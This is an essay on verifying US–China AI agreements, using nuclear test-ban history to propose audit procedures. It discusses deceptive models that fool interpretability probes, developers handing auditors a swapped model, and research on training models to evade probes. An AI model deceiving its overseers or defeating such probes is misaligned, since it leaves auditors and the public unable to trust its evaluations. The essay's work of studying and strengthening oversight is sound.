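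Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also started from the view that every tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

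Baker and colleagues are also cautious about timing. States could start whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation, but a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. For now, the effectiveness of the readiest layers is also the hardest to estimate, because a whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

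Compute evidence does not show whether a model is safe. A developer could declare every chip, account for every hour of use and still produce a model that deceives its overseers. Baker and colleagues take the tests of a model's properties as given and ask how states could run them securely. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many important properties even if they solve the security problems.

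The evidence from chips is still valuable to an auditor because it could solve the problem of the swapped wires. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that neither side can secretly alter. Inspectors could use this to confirm that they are testing the model the developer has deployed, while the developer keeps the model's details secret. This would not confirm that their probe reads the model correctly.

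### When the layers fail together

The appeal of layers comes from multiplication. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of violations, and their misses are independent. The chance that a violation escapes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent, which is impressive for three mediocre checks. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the cheat has found one evasion that beats all of them. The chance of escape becomes

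0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

or about 10.7 percent, more than thirteen times as high. The 10 percent is invented, but any realistic figure would swamp the 0.8. The three checks are still worth having, since a single one would miss 28 percent under the same assumptions.

Decoupling was an evasion of this kind. Larger arrays, deep boreholes and surface waves looked like separate improvements to the Geneva system, but all of them, like the first-motion test the system already relied on, needed the ground to shake. An auditor of an AI model might combine a probe, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and a set of behavioral tests. All three can give clean results if the developer gives the auditor a different model from the one it uses.

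Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent." This is reasonable for establishing which models a developer had trained and where, but less convincing for enforcing a rule against deceptive models. The three technical layers could lead auditors to the right model by different routes, but the auditors might then apply the same flawed test each time. Whistleblowers and interviews offer a better chance of independent evidence, because an employee may know that colleagues trained a model to fool the test.

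More checks of the same kind would do little about a shared weakness. In the example, adding a fourth check that misses 20 percent of violations and fails against the same evasion lowers the chance of escape only from 10.7 to 10.1 percent. If the states instead add a whistleblower program that exposes half of all violations, but works equally well when violators use that evasion, the chance falls to about 5.4 percent.

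## Joint research on evasion and rules for revising a method

Margins and independent evidence can reduce the effect of a new evasion. The parties still have to research how well the evasion works, and then decide how much to rely on their agreed method. In 1960 American and Soviet scientists nearly agreed to do that research together.

### The experiment that Soviet scientists refused

The plan to ban only the larger underground tests created an opportunity for joint research. President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a moratorium on the smaller tests, perhaps for two years, while both sides looked for better ways to detect them. American and Soviet scientists met in May 1960 to discuss the research. Press, who took part, reported that the Soviet scientists agreed to join the research.

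The Soviets would even let the United States set off nuclear explosions for the program, though the Soviet Union would set off none. In return, they wanted to help plan the experiments. They also wanted to open every device before it went off, so that nobody could disguise weapons development as seismic research. Press thought this request was legitimate and that the Americans could eventually agree to it if Congress approved.

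But the Soviet scientists would not accept any tests of decoupling. They admitted that their objection was moral, not scientific, because they thought it was wrong to look for better ways to hide nuclear explosions. The Americans replied that until somebody resolved the problem, or at least understood it, there would be "a cloud of uncertainty over the treaty." Press did not see how the United States could agree to the research program without some decoupling tests, and the two countries never carried out the program.

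The Soviet objection had some force, since a cheat could also learn from experiments on decoupling. But the theory had already been public for five months, so refusing to test it only kept both sides from learning how large the effect was, and the largest guesses did the most harm to the negotiations. Nuclear tests eventually showed that decoupling was much weaker than Latter had calculated, so the experiments helped the monitors more than the cheats. Nobody could have counted on that in 1960, because a test might also have shown that cavities worked better than the theory predicted.

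It is hard to judge how sincere the objection was. That same summer, Soviet scientists fired a dozen chemical charges in cavities in the Kirghizia uranium mine. They may have considered such small tests harmless, or their government may have wanted to study decoupling without helping the Americans do so. Either way, the two countries went on to study decoupling separately.

### Research that paid off without a treaty

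The United States had already started its own program, Vela, under the Defense Department. Press put the cost at some tens of millions of dollars a year. The work was unclassified, and universities did much of it. Bell Telephone Laboratories tried to measure the depth of seismic events more precisely, because most earthquakes happen deeper than anyone could bury a bomb. Oil-industry firms looked for ways to use surface measurements to find a decoupling cavity a thousand feet down, so Vela covered evasion as well as detection.

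Press was most excited about what he called the "giveaway," a plan to re-equip the world's seismograph stations. He compared it to giving cyclotrons to a hundred universities. By the late 1960s the program had supplied identical, calibrated seismographs to about 120 stations in some 60 countries. The lack of such instruments had contributed to the dispute over Logan and Blanca in 1959. With standard instruments, seismologists anywhere could compare their records directly and check what governments told them.

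Press also pointed out that the instruments would greatly improve geophysics even if the negotiations failed, so the government had a reason to pay for them before it had a treaty. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public collection of models with known, planted faults, on which anyone could test an audit method. Developers would find it useful whether or not their governments signed an agreement.

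### Twenty years of rehearsals

Research by one side gives the other side little reason to trust the results. Experts from many countries continued to meet occasionally in Geneva to discuss test-ban monitoring. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after a July 1973 meeting, two Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments.

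The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The Soviet Union and Britain missed its first session but had both joined by the fourth. The group was to specify which stations an international monitoring system would use, how they would send their data, and what the data centers would do with it. It had no power to judge whether anyone had broken a treaty, which probably made it easier for governments to join.

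The group divided the data into two levels. For every signal, a station would routinely report a few measurements, such as its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only on request, for events of particular interest. The group then tested the system in three global trials:

| Trial | What the group tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchange of the routine measurements, mostly over the world's weather-reporting links |
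| 1991 | Exchange of full recordings as well, with data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
| 1995–2000 | A single prototype data center near Washington, with more than 50 countries taking part |

The early participants sent their measurements by telex. By 1991 they were exchanging about 3 megabytes a day, and the figure today is about 36 gigabytes. Because the group was permanent, it could adopt new equipment as it became available and keep most of its earlier agreements. When diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could build on a system that scientists from rival states had run together. The prototype's software went to the treaty's data center in Vienna.

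The trials mainly used natural earthquakes, so they showed that many countries could collect, share and analyze data, but they were a poor test of whether the network could catch a government trying to evade detection.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much shorter and dealt directly with a dispute between the superpowers. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kt but had not come into force, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to convert the seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests into yields. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as cooperation between rivals that helped advance arms control.

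### How treaties let their methods change

The 1996 treaty allows its monitoring methods to be improved. In Article IV, the parties commit to examining additional techniques, such as satellites. Any party can block an ordinary amendment, but Article VII has a faster route for technical changes to the monitoring network. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends such a change, it counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days. This route does not cover the rules for on-site inspections, where governments worry most about spying. Under Article VIII, the parties are to review the treaty ten years after it comes into force and take new scientific developments into account. It has never come into force, so nobody has used these clauses.

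The nuclear safeguards system survived a successful evasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until Iraq's secret weapons program came to light in 1991, its inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments had declared. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the reform that followed. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places.

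The case of Iraq showed that inspectors could confirm that a government's declarations were correct without knowing whether they were complete. An AI audit that examined only declared models would likewise fail to establish whether there were undeclared ones.

Unlike the negotiators of 1959, the IAEA already had a staff, a budget and agreements in force, and most of its members wanted to prevent another secret weapons program like Iraq's. In 1959 the two governments that had to agree on how to fix the detection method were also each other's main suspects. Even with its advantages, the IAEA took six years to complete its reform, and each state then had to decide whether to accept the new protocol.

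### A procedure for AI audits

The procedure described here combines these precedents, and no government has proposed it. Suppose two states use an agreed probe to check a promise not to deploy deceptive models. A laboratory in one of them then finds a way to train a deceptive model that the probe misses.

The laboratory's government would first report the discovery in confidence to a permanent technical body with members from both states. Mayhew and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after years of accusations. They advise states to raise concerns early and, where possible, privately, because positions tend to harden once a dispute is public. A report of an evasion should not count as an accusation or a confession.

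Scientists from both states would then try to reproduce the result on models that neither state regards as secret. In November 1959 the Soviet scientists could fairly say that nobody had shown decoupling to work in practice. A joint trial would answer that kind of objection and protect against a state exaggerating an evasion because it wants to leave the agreement.

The trial has to produce error rates, because "the probe can fail" tells a government very little. Suppose the probe normally misses 10 percent of deceptive models but misses 60 percent of those trained with the new method. If q is the chance that a cheating state uses the method, the probe's overall miss rate is

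m = (1 − q) × 0.1 + q × 0.6

Suppose also that, before the audit, the other state sees a 10 percent chance of a violation. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance of a violation after a clean audit is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

| Chance that a cheat uses the evasion | Violations the probe misses | Chance of a violation after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 35% | 3.7% |
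| 100% | 60% | 6.3% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an audit's value depends on how many people know about an evasion as well as how well the evasion works. A clean result that used to cut the risk to about a ninth of its original level would, at worst, cut it only to slightly less than two thirds. The real figures would also be uncertain. If the probe caught 20 of 50 models trained with the new method, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 percent.

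While the scientists worked on a repair, the states would limit what the probe could certify. An evasion that hides deception weakens the evidence from a clean reading but not from a suspicious one, so the states could keep using the probe to raise questions and stop using it to clear models. British and American specialists did something similar in September 1959, with their footnote excluding muffled explosions. If an agreed procedure had included such a limit, the two sides might have had an alternative to accepting the Geneva figures in full or discarding them.

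The state under audit could use an interim limit to escape auditing. To prevent this, the rules might require it to provide extra evidence while the limit lasts, for example by accepting additional follow-up audits chosen at random. Both states would then have a reason to finish repairing the method.

The 90-day rule would not help much with revision, because in an agreement between two states either state can object every time. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the standard in advance. For example, a new probe might replace the old one if it caught at least 85 percent of deceptive models in a blind trial and wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of honest ones. Choosing those percentages would still be a political judgment, but the states would make it before they knew which side the result would favor.

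Finally, auditors would apply the revised method to old evidence. Seismologists do this regularly. Denny and Goodman, for example, got a new answer from the Sterling records 24 years after the explosion. IAEA inspectors did something comparable in South Africa in the 1990s, using very broad access to reconstruct a weapons program that the country had already dismantled. For AI, the most useful evidence to keep would be a copy of each audited model, since auditors can rerun it to reproduce its activations.

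Daley points out that keeping such records is risky because a rival could learn from the stored data with future analytical tools as well as present ones. The state under audit could therefore keep the copy itself and give the rival only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The rival could learn nothing useful about the model from the hash, but could use it later to confirm that it was testing the original. It would still depend on the audited state to produce the copy, so the agreement would have to treat a missing copy as a serious matter.

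### Who may look for evasions

Latter's theory came from laboratories that Teller had asked to find flaws in the Geneva system. If an agreement had allowed only neutral scientists to study evasion, they might have missed it. AI developers are in the best position to study evasion because they have the most advanced models, but they are also the organizations under audit. Outside researchers can find many evasion methods on open models, but may not be able to tell whether those methods work on the largest ones.

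An agreement should probably say explicitly that studying evasion is not a violation. Otherwise honest laboratories might stop and leave the subject to cheats. But an experimental model trained to fool a probe looks just like a violation, so a blanket permission would give cheats an excuse. Laboratories could register such experiments in advance and promise not to deploy the resulting models. The rival state might reasonably ask to inspect the models, much as the Soviet scientists asked to open the American devices.

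Cooperation has its own risks. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might work together on AI safety, and judge verification methods and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations or research infrastructure. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already said about a model, so research on it is unlikely to make models more capable. The main danger is that one side will plant a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

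Evaluations are more sensitive because testers need techniques for getting a model's best performance, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks. Joint testing may also require giving the rival privileged access to the models.

Research on evading a probe carries some of both kinds of risk. The probe is a verification tool, but testing it properly means training models to deceive and recording what happens inside them. Two states could safely do this on small open models. They would find it much harder to share such work on their most advanced models, which an agreement would mainly cover. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing a technique's benefit to safety against its benefit to capability. If it made models 25 percent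 safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks a country would probably want even its adversaries to use it. An improved probe would often pass this test, but a method for beating one would mainly help those with something to hide.

### Publishing the result without the recipe

Daley wants experts to "red-team doubt without publishing an evasion manual," where red-teaming means deliberately attacking something to find its weaknesses. The experts would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to imagine, disclose who paid for the work, and have independent teams repeat it. Some results could be public. For more sensitive ones, a panel that both sides trusted would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Daley acknowledges that this cannot work if the parties do not trust the panel.

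The Berkner Panel published a single cautious figure, a factor of ten, and outsiders could not tell from it that the estimates behind it went much higher. When a conclusion is published without its method, readers have to take it on trust, so they should at least be given the range of estimates.

Secrecy would probably also be less effective for AI. Testing decoupling with a nuclear explosion required a bomb and a very large underground cavity, whereas a graduate student with an open model can test a way of evading a probe. Researchers have already published such methods. Software companies often handle a similar problem by asking anyone who finds a security flaw to tell the maker privately and wait a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. In the example above, publication would raise q, the chance that a cheat uses the evasion, so the delay is useful if auditors can reduce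 the 60 percent miss rate before it ends.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that better control techniques give no lasting advantage, because a rival that lacks them may build a model that endangers everyone. It adds that the United States might gain from publishing some safety practices even if China did not. This argument is persuasive for methods of making models safe, but less so for evasion research, because the same paper may explain how to repair a probe and how to beat it. It seems reasonable to publish evasion research after a delay by default, and to keep it secret for longer only when nobody has found a repair.

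### Findings that a state keeps to itself

A government that discovers a way to evade detection may prefer to say nothing, and no procedure can force it to reveal what only it knows. It could use the trick, or save it as an excuse for leaving the agreement later. It might also want to avoid trouble, which is why Dulles would have preferred to keep the Nevada results quiet.

A state would have more reason to report an evasion method if others were likely to find it anyway. If outsiders had a 50 percent chance each year of discovering the method independently, the chance that it was still secret after three years would be 12.5 percent. Storing copies of models would then make the method dangerous to use, because improved probes could find a violation that today's probe missed, as long as the copy still existed. Public funding for independent research on evasion would make both kinds of discovery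 more likely.

States sometimes help a rival when the rival's ignorance threatens them too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents.

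Some failures of AI audits can give rivals a reason to share what they find. If training accidentally teaches a model to hide from probes, its developer can no longer rely on them to oversee it. The developer would want to hear about the problem from anyone, and a rival has little reason to want a dangerous model loose in the world. Governments would be more willing to share findings about accidental hiding than about tricks that work only when used deliberately. Deciding which kind they had found would be harder, since a cheat could copy a training accident that hides deception.

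The IAEA also has a voluntary reporting scheme that lets states give it more information, more often, than their agreements require. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers could volunteer incident reports and red-teaming results in the same way. She rates this as only moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' willingness. Voluntary reporting would do little against a state determined to cheat, but it might bring in reports of many accidental failures.

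### Keeping up with new models

The nuclear precedents are slow. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years, safeguards reform took six years, and the test-ban treaty provides for a review every ten years. OpenAI revised its view of how training affects a model's control over its written reasoning in eight months. Daley accepts that an AI version of the expert group could not take decades and calls for short cycles that the parties can revise.

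One way to shorten the cycle is to approve a method only for particular models. Each new model would then need its own calibration. If calibration takes a time t and developers use a model for a time L, and they deploy it without waiting, the audit can cover at most

1 − t/L

of the model's time in use. For a model in use for six months, a three-month calibration leaves half of that time uncovered. A two-week calibration leaves about 8 percent. Developers could close the gap by waiting for the calibration before they deployed anything, but companies in a race would resist a three-month delay much more than a two-week one.

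Two weeks might be realistic for routine work if auditors had standard training recipes for planting known kinds of deception in a copy of each new model. They would also need the developer's cooperation and a lot of computing power. A newly discovered evasion would take longer to investigate, and the interim limits would have to cover that period.

If evasions appeared faster than scientists could repair the probe, the limits would never end. The states could agree in advance to retire any method that had been unusable for clearing models for, say, more than half of the previous two years. Otherwise they might go on conducting audits that reassured the public long after the experts had stopped trusting them.

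### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The United States and China are still far from needing such rules. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

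Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the subject of audits on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remained far apart on binding rules. Sheehan had written in July that enforceable, mutually binding agreements were probably not possible yet, and the autumn's talks give little reason to disagree.

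Such talks can lapse easily, as an earlier attempt shows. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, outlasted several American presidents and the Soviet Union. It belonged to an international conference, and most of its members were specialists who returned repeatedly.

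People in both countries want to begin with technical work. A Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes exchanges on safety evaluation, along with joint or parallel exercises. The Center for American Progress wants a working group to explore what China means by its own proposal for "joint testing." The two governments could start by giving a team in each country the same open model and the same probe. Both teams would try to defeat the probe, and the governments would compare how often they succeeded. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or promise anything about its own models, and both would have measured the probe's error rate.
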